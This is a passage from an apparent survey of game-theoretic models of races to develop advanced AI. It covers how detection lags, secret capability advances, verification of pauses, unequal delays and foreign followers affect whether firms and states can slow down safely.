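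Doubling the uncertainty lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, because a sprint then decides the winner less reliably. Reducing W to 0.7 has a similar effect. A large lead can make the two states choose differently. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and C is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, each regardless of what the other does.

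This model may make a moratorium look more attractive than it would be in practice, because it assumes that a state that pauses can still build superintelligence later, with no risk. The state is therefore choosing between slow, safe development and fast, risky development. A pause that left the eventual risk unchanged would be worth much less. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a contest with several moves might turn out differently.

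*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm again decides only once, so none can threaten to speed up later. Instead, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer course leads its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off.

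The commitment has to be credible because a firm that remained free to choose would want to shift its resources back to speed. This result is more hopeful than the pacing game's, in which a leader that slows down alone loses. The results differ because the rival in the pacing game's racing equilibrium races at full speed whatever the leader does, while the rival in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model adjusts to the commitment.

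They also find that when the market has too many firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of investment timing. Under some conditions, firms deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss, and even a larger shared catastrophe does not stop them.

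That seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, whose states always pause if the catastrophe is bad enough. The disagreement depends on how much one party's restraint reduces the danger. In their model, when two evenly matched states race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent, but the risk also falls, to about 12 percent. If C is large enough, that three-point reduction in risk is worth the lower chance of winning. If a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, restraint doesn't reduce the risk, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the decision.

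### When a response comes too late

A race with many rounds does not always give rivals time to respond. In Han and colleagues' race, an unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. When the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, and payoffs are scaled so that two safe developers get 1 each, two unsafe developers get s(1 − p) each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 2s(1 − p), and the safe one gets almost nothing.

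With s = 1.5, this is a deadlock when p is below 33 percent, a prisoner's dilemma between 33 and 67 percent, and a stag hunt above that. Han and colleagues study a population whose members copy whoever does well. In a close contest, the strategy that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents wins out, so safe behaviour becomes the norm only when p is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would be better off if all developed safely.

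The strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival does not prevent this in a short race. A developer that spends the first round being safe falls behind, and once both are working at the same speed it cannot catch up, so its rival takes the whole prize. The threat of racing does work in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, where a rival that responds at once loses no ground and profits continue for as long as no disaster happens. How well the threat works therefore depends on how much a cheater can gain before anyone responds.

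When the race lasts a million rounds instead of a hundred, income along the way matters more than the prize, and safe and copying developers come to dominate. When risk is low, Han and colleagues find the opposite problem, where developers stay safe although society would gain from faster work.

More competitors make matters worse in the short race, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the careful ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few, but it hardly changed when everyone had the same number of competitors.

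### Deploying too early and waiting too long

In the models so far, firms wait too little. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also make them wait too long. Two firms each choose between deploying their AI now and testing it for one period first. A safe system earns a firm alone in the market a profit of 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs the firm a liability L. A firm that deploys early and proves safe keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later.

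Suppose each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, L is 5, and testing always reveals whether a system is safe. A firm that deploys immediately would lose 0.2 on average in the first period, and the two firms' combined payoff would be highest if both waited. The outcome depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps. In the table, the systems' risks are partly correlated, so a fault in one makes a fault in the other more likely, and both periods count equally.

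| Early firm's later market share | Wait together | Deploy alone | Deploy together | Wait alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.440 | 0.312 | 0.340 | 0.368 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.440 | 0.384 | 0.340 | 0.296 | Both wait or both deploy |
| 80% | 0.440 | 0.456 | 0.340 | 0.224 | Both deploy |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at 80 percent, a stag hunt at 70 percent and a harmony game at 60 percent. Choi and colleagues attribute the stag hunt to fear of missing out. A firm is more eager to deploy early if its rival does, partly because two firms that share the market also share the first period's expected loss. Confidence that the rival will wait would be enough to prevent the race at 70 percent, but not at 80 percent.

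Firms can wait too long when testing is unreliable and their two systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Each firm can then learn whether its own system is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. In one example, there is a 25 percent chance that the systems are unsafe, the test catches three quarters of unsafe systems, and the early market share is 70 percent. If only one firm deploys now, its expected payoff is 0.025, while the firm that watches expects 0.225. Neither therefore goes first, and each gets 0.102, less than the 0.125 each would get if they deployed together.

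This result depends on two features that the pacing game lacks. Deployment reveals information that rivals can use for free, and a firm can withdraw a faulty system before it does further harm. If the worst accidents were irreversible, waiting for someone else to have one would be far less attractive.

Also, the firms wait too long only from their own point of view. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would greatly harm society, the best outcome is usually for neither firm to deploy in the first period.

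## Models of late detection: how quickly a secret advance must be seen

In the pacing game, two firms can hold back together because each would see the other speed up and could immediately race in response. AI companies see each other less clearly, learning most about a rival's progress when it releases a model, which it may already have been using for months. The *detection lag* is the time between a rival's action and when the others learn of it. A *secret advance* is capability development that a party hides from the others during an agreed delay.

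Fudenberg and Koh add a lag to the pacing game at the end of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm keeps its new models internal for a fixed time L before releasing them. Until release, the models earn nothing, pose no danger and are invisible to the rival. The firms start even, and so far both have advanced only at speed g, the rate at which safety advances.

### How a secret advance becomes a lasting lead

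Suppose g is 0.5, so that pacing means working at half speed, and one firm secretly goes to full speed at time 0.

1. Until time L, the firm's releases still come from the period when it was pacing, so the rival notices nothing.
2. At time L, the first models from the faster period come out. The rival sees that the firm has cheated and starts to race. By now the firm has developed L(1 − g) more than the rival.
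3. The rival's own faster work reaches the public only at time 2L. Between L and 2L, the cheater's public models improve at full speed while the rival's still improve at half speed.
4. After 2L, both firms advance at full speed. Neither can go any faster, so the cheater keeps its lead of L(1 − g) for good.

If the lag is 0.6, the lasting lead is 0.3. With the profit rates from the earlier example (a = 2 and b = 1), this lead makes the cheater's profit about 35 percent higher than in a level race at the same capability.

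### The longest tolerable lag

Pacing remains an equilibrium only if cheating is worth no more than pacing, so the longest tolerable lag is the one at which the two are worth the same. Take a constant hazard h and a discount rate of 3. Pacing together forever is then worth 0.4 per unit of initial profit. Cheating, counted from the moment it first affects profits, is worth

1/(1.5 + h) − [1/(1.5 + h) − 1/(2 + h)] e^(−(1.5 + h)L).

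The first term is what cheating would bring if the rival never responded. The bracket is the amount that an immediate response would take away, and the exponential is the share of that loss that remains when the response comes late. As L grows, the exponential shrinks towards zero and cheating becomes more attractive. Setting the expression equal to 0.4 gives the longest tolerable lag:

L* = −ln[0.8(1 − h)(2 + h)] / (1.5 + h).

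| Hazard | Cheating, immediate response | Cheating, no response | Longest tolerable lag | Cheater's lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | no limit | – |

These figures are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula, for values they do not work out themselves, and the lags are in the model's own units of time. The lag matters only between the two cutoffs, because below 0.5 the firms would not pace whatever the lag, and from 1.0 upwards they would not gain from cheating even if it went undetected. At exactly 0.5 they are indifferent, so any lag leads them to cheat.

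Detection therefore has to be fastest when the firms think the danger is only moderate. The model assumes that both firms know the same hazard. If they disagreed about it, then with a lag of 0.4, a firm that put the hazard at 0.9 would keep to the agreement, while one that put it at 0.7 would want to cheat. The lag would have to be short enough to deter the less worried firm.

These lags are hard to convert into months. A joint race multiplies each firm's profit by about 2.7 in one unit of time. If that took two years, the longest tolerable lag would be about 5 months at a hazard of 0.7 and about 15 months at 0.9. But these figures use a discount rate of 3, which makes the firms very impatient: they value a profit due one unit later at only 5 percent of its full amount. At a rate of 1.5, the two lags rise from 0.20 and 0.61 units to 0.47 and 1.41. The direction of these effects is more reliable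 than the exact numbers.

Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a race stays believable in this range even when the rival doesn't know how far ahead the cheater is, because racing is the rival's best reply whatever the cheater has hidden. At a hazard of 0.9, each unit of capability that a firm gives up lowers the logarithm of its profit by 2 but lowers cumulative hazard by at most 1.8, so the rival would lose more in profit than it would gain in safety by slowing down.

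A short detection lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because when rivals start level, it is also an equilibrium for all of them to race, whatever the lag.

### The gap between internal and public models

In the pacing game, each release reveals exactly where the firm stood L earlier. This fixed lag is a simplification, since companies choose when to release a model and which version to sell. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what researchers thought companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20 percent expected companies to release them. One thought that a company would keep its strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained from it. Rivals would then see a release without learning how capable the company's best system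 was.

A hidden model could also help its developer make further secret advances. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that companies may hold back models that greatly speed up AI research, for fear of helping their competitors. In the pacing game, hidden models do not help with research. If they did, a cheater would gain more than L(1 − g) before anyone could respond, and the tolerable lag would be shorter. But if hidden models were already dangerous, a cheater would face some of the risk sooner, which would make cheating less tempting.

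Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, used a chart from METR, which evaluates AI systems, to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to the public. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. If a point on that index takes as long to gain as a point on Epoch AI's, the gap was roughly four months. It may grow if companies become more cautious about releases. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported safety fears about unreleased models among staff at both companies.

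This is a problem for one of the simplest shared delays, a required testing period before release. If every lab has to test its models for six months and the results stay private, rivals learn about each advance six months later than they otherwise would. If one unit of time is again two years and the hazard is 0.7, the longest tolerable lag is about five months, so the testing period alone would be enough to undermine an agreement to pace. The labs could avoid this by telling each other, when a test begins, how capable the model is.

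Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, instead proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. This would make it harder for companies that rely on their models for research to build several hidden generations in a row. But someone would still have to check which models companies use internally, and the rule would pressure companies to release models they consider unsafe.

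### When a firm has to show that it has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. The upper limit on how far the firms go holds only if each sees the other stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The news is always true, but it does not reveal when the rival stopped. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still working or has already stopped.

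In the main example, a firm's profit grows by 50 percent per unit of its own technology and shrinks by 25 percent per unit of its rival's. The hazard rate is 1 while either firm is developing, so a disaster would come after one unit of time on average. The discount rate is 0.1. If both firms stop at once, each gets a payoff of 10 per unit of current profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18. If each firm could see the other's advances immediately, both would stop at the start.

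The table shows what happens to a firm that stops first, and to a firm that keeps going after its rival has stopped and then stops when the news arrives. The payoffs are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Mean detection lag | Stop first | Stop second | Stop together | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 | 10 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 | 10 | 1.18 |
| 0.05 | 9.41 | 9.76 | 10 | 1.18 |

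Stopping second is better than stopping first at every lag. The firm that stops first freezes its own technology, while its rival takes the first firm's profit, keeps improving, and ends up with the better technology. The danger also continues until the rival hears the news. Both would do best to stop at the same moment, but a firm that is unsure of the moment would rather stop late than early.

When the mean lag is longer than 15 units, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, because each firm will stop only if it hears that the other has, and so neither stops. This is the worst equilibrium, and a disaster is certain in it. In another equilibrium, both firms stop together because each is confident that the other will.

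The threshold lag of 15 units seems long when a disaster comes after one unit on average. At that lag, the news reaches the rival before a disaster only one time in 16. Stopping is still barely worthwhile because the safe outcome is so much better than the race. If firms valued safety less, the news would have to reach the rival sooner for stopping to be worthwhile.

With a mean lag below 15, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still continue for a while, each hoping the other will stop first, which game theorists call a war of attrition. A short lag limits how long this can last. At a mean lag of 0.05, stopping second is worth 0.34 more than stopping first, but if both hold out for 0.05 units of time, each loses about 0.37. A firm that waited much longer than the mean lag would therefore lose more than it could hope to gain.

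Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result. When news is fast enough, the leading technology's expected overshoot beyond the limit for immediate news is of the same order as the mean lag. Halving a short lag roughly halves the overshoot that the proof allows. In this example, however, the proof applies only to mean lags below about 0.05, although the firms eventually stop at any lag below 15.

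### Rivals who may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop once it heard the news. Now suppose the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh treat such a rival as irrational, but a company that saw no danger in continuing would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational.

In the example, with a mean lag of 2, trust falls into three zones:

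- **Below about 9 percent**, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would too often be the only one.
- **Between about 9 and 17 percent**, rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, but they can also race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- **Above about 17 percent**, a firm would stop first if it thought its rival was likely to hold out, so rational firms can no longer be certain to race forever. The chance that two of them do so is at most the square of the ratio between the threshold odds and the actual odds. If trust is 50 percent, that is about 4 percent.

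Changing the speed of detection shifts these boundaries, though not all in the same direction. The next table holds trust at about 8 percent (odds of 0.09) and shortens the detection lag. It gives the expected payoff from stopping on a date when a rational rival would also stop, from racing on that date until the rival's stop is confirmed, and from stopping first.

| Mean lag | Stop on agreed date | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race forever | Outcome |
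|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Rational firms stop together, or race forever |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Both race forever |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | One can stop first and a rational rival follow |

At a mean lag of 4, a firm that waits for confirmation keeps running the risk of a disaster long after its rival has stopped, so it does better to stop on the agreed date. When the mean lag falls to 1, this period of risk is short enough that waiting becomes the better choice. But if both firms wait, neither stops, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so no other arrangement to stop replaces the agreement.

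At a lag of 0.5, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival would hear of it soon enough. In this example, the agreed stop fails once the mean lag drops below about 2.3, and stopping first becomes worthwhile below about 0.56. Between those two values, faster detection has made both firms worse off.

In the same example, this setback occurs only when trust is in a narrow range, between about 7 and 12 percent. With more trust, shortening the lag leads directly from the middle zone to the high one. With less, the firms race forever unless news is fast enough for one of them to stop first, and below about 5 percent no speed of detection is enough. These percentages depend on the payoffs. They are low here because a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race, so even a small chance of a cooperative rival is valuable.

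The good outcome at a lag of 0.5 is far from assured. Under Fudenberg and Koh's bound, two rational firms could race forever with a probability of up to about 90 percent, compared with up to 30 percent when news is immediate. There is also an equilibrium at these lags in which rational firms always stop, but it requires them to settle which will go first.

### Catching a rival and proving a stop

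The two games require different kinds of evidence. To keep a pacing agreement, each firm has to find out when its rival is going too fast, which the rival wants to hide. To end a race, each firm has to find out that its rival has stopped, which the rival wants known. If no evidence appears, the firms carry on as before, keeping to the agreement in the first game and racing in the second.

Catching a rival therefore requires disclosure that a company cannot switch off. If it could choose when to report, it would report while it was complying and stop when it was not. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. In the pacing game, a shorter lag never makes cheating more attractive, so there is no reason to limit how quickly companies report.

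*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report on the capabilities, use, safety measures and governance of their internal models. The information on capabilities and use would be the most relevant to catching a secret advance. The proposals cover public reports and confidential reports to regulators, such as those that laws in California and New York require. In the pacing game, the cheater fears its rival's response, so a confidential report would shorten the lag only if the regulator alerted the other companies or acted itself.

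The game also leaves out a drawback of disclosure. A report explaining how a company made progress would help rivals copy its methods. To respond, rivals need to know how capable the system is, and reporting that gives away less. The problem is harder between states because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security, as Gan notes from earlier work on arms control.

A company that wants to prove it has stopped must account for all the computing power and staff that could be continuing the work. Even a detailed report on its best model does not rule out a training run somewhere else. The company has a reason to cooperate with whoever checks this, because its own profits and safety depend on its rival believing it.

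In *Racing to Ruin*, one true message is enough to prove permanently that a company has stopped. Most proposed pauses are temporary, however, and a company that proved in March that it had stopped could start again in April. It would have to keep proving that it was still stopped, and its rivals would again have to look for a secret advance. Fudenberg and Koh leave the case of firms that can restart for future work.

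When companies distrust each other, building trust can also sometimes be a better use of effort than speeding up confirmation. At a mean lag of 1 and trust of 8 percent, both firms in the example race forever. Halving the lag would make it worthwhile for one of them to stop first, but so would raising trust to 12 percent at the same lag. A company could build trust by showing beforehand that it would be willing to stop, for example by publishing the conditions under which it would stop and keeping to them in smaller cases.

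## Models of unequal delays and of rivals who stay outside

A common rule can make one rival wait longer than another even when nobody cheats. Most rules set a standard, a level of capability or a date, and laboratories at different stages of development meet these at different times. In the two-lab example, A would finish in month 18 and B in month 24 without a delay. Under any rule, A's new lead is its original six months plus B's wait minus A's wait. If A waits more than six months longer than B, B finishes first.

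The last column of the table uses the contest formula from Gan's model of racing labs. Each month that A waits longer than B lowers A's odds against B by about 7 percent.

| Rule | A waits | B waits | A finishes | B finishes | A's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | month 18 | month 24 | 61% |
| Test that takes A 6 months and B 2 | 6 | 2 | month 24 | month 26 | 54% |
| Test that takes A 9 months and B 2 | 9 | 2 | month 27 | month 26 | 48% |
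| Capability ceiling, lifted in month 16 | 4 | 0 | month 22 | month 24 | 54% |
| Capability ceiling, lifted in month 20 | 8 | 2 | month 26 | month 26 | 50% |
| Six-month test for training runs that start after month 12 | 0 | 6 | month 18 | month 30 | 71% |

A leader may need longer to pass a test because its system can do things nobody has tested before, while a follower can reuse the leader's methods. Drug review also applies a common standard but leads to unequal waits.

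The ceiling in the table is a level that A reaches in month 12 and B in month 18. A has to stop there first, while B continues until it reaches the same level. If the ceiling is still in place by then, A's lead disappears, whether it was six months or three years.

The last row assumes that A starts its final training run in month 10 and B in month 16. If the test is required only for runs that start after month 12, A is exempt and its lead doubles. Labs that agree a test is needed may therefore still disagree about its start date.

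A minimum wait would make the delays under such rules more equal. If both labs had to wait at least six months, a test that takes A six months and B two months would not change the lead. But B would spend four months waiting with a system that had already passed, so the extra wait would protect A's position without making B's system safer.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Delay is most unequal when only one lab accepts it. Gan starts from the three-lab race, in which 50 percent of computing power goes to capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and lets the other two choose their best response.

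| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

The last column uses Gan's formulas for arrival dates and prize odds. Each lab starts with a 33 percent chance of winning the prize. In every row, one lab's restraint achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

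In the most extreme case, the restrained lab almost stops its own research, which removes nearly a third of the industry's hazard. If the other labs did not react, risk would fall from 75 to about 61 percent. They slow down in response, which lowers it further to 57 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the lab's own restraint, and the lab gives up nearly all of its chance of winning.

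The rivals slow down because their prospects have improved. With one competitor out of contention, each has almost a 50 percent chance of the prize. A month's head start now adds more to a lab's chance of winning, because a contest between two labs is closer than one between three. But each lab also has more to lose in a catastrophe. With Gan's numbers, this second effect is larger, so the hazard reduction that a rival requires before it accepts another month of delay falls from 8.3 to about 7.6 percent.

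With a smaller prize, the rivals could speed up instead. If one of N labs makes a slight cut, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each lab keeps whoever wins. That multiple is zero for two labs, three for three labs and eight for four. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times each lab's other business, so a slight cut has no effect on the rivals. If the prize were worth half as much as that business, even near-total restraint by one lab would make speed slightly more attractive to the other two.

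Each lab in this model chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot offer to slow down only while the others do. The results therefore apply to unconditional pledges. A conditional pledge would be closer to the pacing game, where each firm can resume racing if its rival does.

### Leaders, laggards and enmity

Unequal delays also change how far apart rivals are when they next choose between speed and safety. Two models of races between states give different results on whether a smaller gap is safer.

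In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Once it has fully mastered the technology, it can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing to the rival lowers a state's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that represents enmity.

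A simplified calculation shows when a laggard would gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. Deploying now would give it a chance w of winning and a chance q of causing a disaster. Winning saves it the loss e, while a disaster is worse than losing by 1 − e, so the gamble pays if

e × w > (1 − e) × q.

With w at 30 percent and q at 10 percent, a laggard with an enmity of 0.2 would hold back, because 0.06 is less than 0.08. At an enmity of 0.5 it would gamble, because 0.15 is more than 0.05. If its chance of winning were only 5 percent, it would hold back even at an enmity of 0.5.

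In the full model, the laggard may also catch up, which gives it another reason to wait, but enmity and capability matter in the same way. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In that case, closing the gap increases the shared danger. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the risky technology even while behind, and closing the gap reduces the danger.

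A rule that holds back only the leader could therefore make a desperate follower more careful, or bring a follower that had given up back into the race. The outcome depends on how hostile and how capable the follower is, not only on the size of the gap.

In the same model, safety knowledge gained while waiting can make the race more dangerous by encouraging rivals to deploy. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the leader and the laggard both deploy their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything until one of them learns more. Research that lowered this risk from 21 to 16 percent would make each deployment safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. Larger improvements would eventually make the race safer again. A shared delay that ended with safety research half finished could therefore increase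 the overall danger, especially between rivals that had been holding back out of caution.

The other model, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extends the 2013 race model, in which each side has a fixed capability and chooses its safety level once. It adds a decisiveness parameter, which measures how much a small lead in performance (capability minus safety) affects the odds of winning.

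When both capabilities are public and the better performer always wins, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by enmity, capped at one. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of two thirds, and the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If an unequal rule cut the gap to 0.3, the leader would choose one third, and the chance of disaster would double to 67 percent.

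The models disagree mainly because catching up means something different in each. In the first model, a state that catches up has learned how to make a weaker version safer, and it can still wait for more knowledge. In the second model, it has only become a stronger competitor, and neither state can wait. A follower is closer to the first case if it uses a leader's delay for safety research, and closer to the second if it uses the delay to improve capability.

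Checking that rivals are keeping to a delay may also reveal how capable they are. A race is usually safer when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, but it is more dangerous when decisiveness (how much a performance lead raises a state's odds of winning) is high. In one example, public knowledge starts to make the race more dangerous when a performance lead of 0.1 multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 1.8. Inspections during a pause might therefore make a later race more dangerous if they showed the rivals that they were nearly level and the pause then broke down.

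Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that wrongly thinks it is behind may refuse a delay, or break one, to catch up. In 1957, for example, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up its own force quickly, and in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles to its own 40.

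The model also covers races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions remove only part of the danger. If both states' tests matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows any capabilities, safety falls by 45 percent from any level below full safety. Rivals outside an agreement can similarly endanger its members, however careful those members are.

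### How long an outsider needs to catch up

An outsider is a developer or country that is not bound by the shared delay. Everyone inside the agreement then resembles Gan's restrained lab, and the delay can last only until the outsider catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan derives this time for a leader that stops completely. Let a be the speed of the follower's own research, and d the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month. The derivation has three steps:

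1. When the gap is G, the follower closes it at speed a + dG.
2. The ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops, again called u, is dG/a for the gap at that moment.
3. The gap then reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u)/d.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, d is about 13 percent a month and u is 3.9. The follower at first gains 16.6 points a month, 13.2 by copying and 3.4 through its own research. At that speed it would close the gap in six months, so it is six months behind a leader moving at the same speed. If the leader halts, however, copying slows down as the follower approaches. After six months the follower has closed only 69 of the 100 points, and it needs another six months to close the rest.

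The 12-month catch-up time is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan fitted the formula to it. With that catch-up time, copying would supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, the low end of the group's range, and 58 percent if it were eight months, the high end. Gan's full simulation, in which research accelerates, uses values fitted separately to the same targets. In it, copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

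### The speed that keeps a leader ahead

A leader could slow down instead of stopping. If it moves at a steady speed v, the gap changes by v − a − dG each month and settles where these terms balance, at

G = (v − a)/d.

If v is at least a, the gap never reaches zero. If v is below a, the balance point is negative, so the follower overtakes the leader if both keep going long enough. To stay ahead, the leader therefore has to advance at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. It does not have to match the extra speed the follower gets from copying, because that shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

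In the example, the threshold is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the leader's original speed. A leader that moved at half its original speed would stay ahead permanently, but the gap would shrink from 100 to about 37 points. If the leader then had to stop, the follower would catch up in less than seven months instead of 12. Slowing down can therefore keep a leader in first place but use up much of the time it would have for a later pause.

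A foreign follower therefore limits how far a common rule can slow the leading country's labs. With no foreign rival, the rule that maximises the labs' combined payoff cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power. At that level, the simulated follower would overtake after about 13.6 months. To be sure of staying ahead, the leading country has to devote about 0.86 percent of its computing power to capability research. This is a small fraction of the 50 percent that its labs devote when racing, because the simulated follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. The minimum would be higher if the follower's own research were stronger.

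The leading country can also gain time by slowing the follower. In the constant-speed example, cutting either the follower's own research or its copying by a tenth adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In the full simulation, halving the follower's copying rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting its own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. Gan treats better protection of algorithms as a way to reduce copying and hardware restrictions as a way to slow research, but does not estimate what either would cost or whether it could achieve such cuts.

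Halving the rate of copying would lower the simulated global risk from 29 to 18 percent if the leader used the extra time to extend a pause for safety research. Without the longer pause, the risk would fall only to 25 percent, so most of the benefit depends on the pause.

### Rules in one country while another races

A rule that reduces the risk from the leading country's own AI development can increase global risk. Gan compares rules for the leader while a follower six months behind develops at full speed. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but raises global risk, which includes the follower's, from 80 to 97 percent. A lag on research models, which requires labs to do AI research with models that are some months old, lowers the leader's chance to 68 percent but raises global risk to 87 percent.

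The table's middle columns split the global risk by which country causes the catastrophe, so they add up to the global risk, apart from rounding. The last column drops an important assumption about how the danger ends.

| Leading country's rule | Global risk | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk if both countries' dangers continue until each finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, both race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
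| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

The ceiling and the lag do badly because they slow the leader mainly late in the takeoff, when systems are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower catches up during this time, so the world faces two highly capable programmes instead of one. In the simulation, the follower also learns about safety at half the leader's rate, so its systems are more dangerous at the same level of capability.

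A pause at the start works better, as it does without a foreign rival, because the safety knowledge comes before the stronger systems. But 12 months is the longest pause the follower allows, and it leaves the leader with no lead when it restarts. The rule that allots 5 percent to capability research spreads the delay over the whole takeoff and leaves the leader with a catch-up time of at least 4.5 months throughout.

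These comparisons use one set of assumptions about the follower and one version of each rule, so they do not show that every risk ceiling would be harmful. A ceiling that bound both countries would not give the follower the same opportunity.

The first three columns of results also assume that the first country to complete its takeoff ends the danger from both countries, for example by using its system to protect against the other's. This assumption gives the leader a strong reason to finish quickly, even when its own development is risky. Gan describes it as substantive and not derived from the model.

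If the first arrival does not end the danger, the follower continues its dangerous development after the leader has finished. The 12-month pause then leaves a global risk of 94 percent instead of 29, and the ceiling is no worse than a race, since both give 99 percent. Spending 0.85 percent on capability research also becomes safer than spending 5 percent, with a risk of 67 percent compared with 86, whereas the opposite is true if the first arrival ends the danger. A slower leader gives the follower less to copy and more time to learn about safety before it reaches the most dangerous levels.

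The follower's safety work then becomes much more important. If the follower learned about safety at the leader's baseline rate, global risk after the 12-month pause would fall from 94 to 62 percent. If it kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, risk would fall to 47 percent. So a country that doubts it can end a foreign danger by finishing first has good reason to share its safety research, even with a rival that refuses to pause.

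### What the measured lags imply

Actual outsiders are fairly close behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months for open-weight models and seven months for Chinese ones. These followers would need about 8 and 14 months, respectively, to catch a halted leader if they copied as much as Gan's follower does, but only four and seven if they copied nothing. Test scores don't show how a developer reached them, so these measurements cannot establish how long the leaders could delay without being caught.

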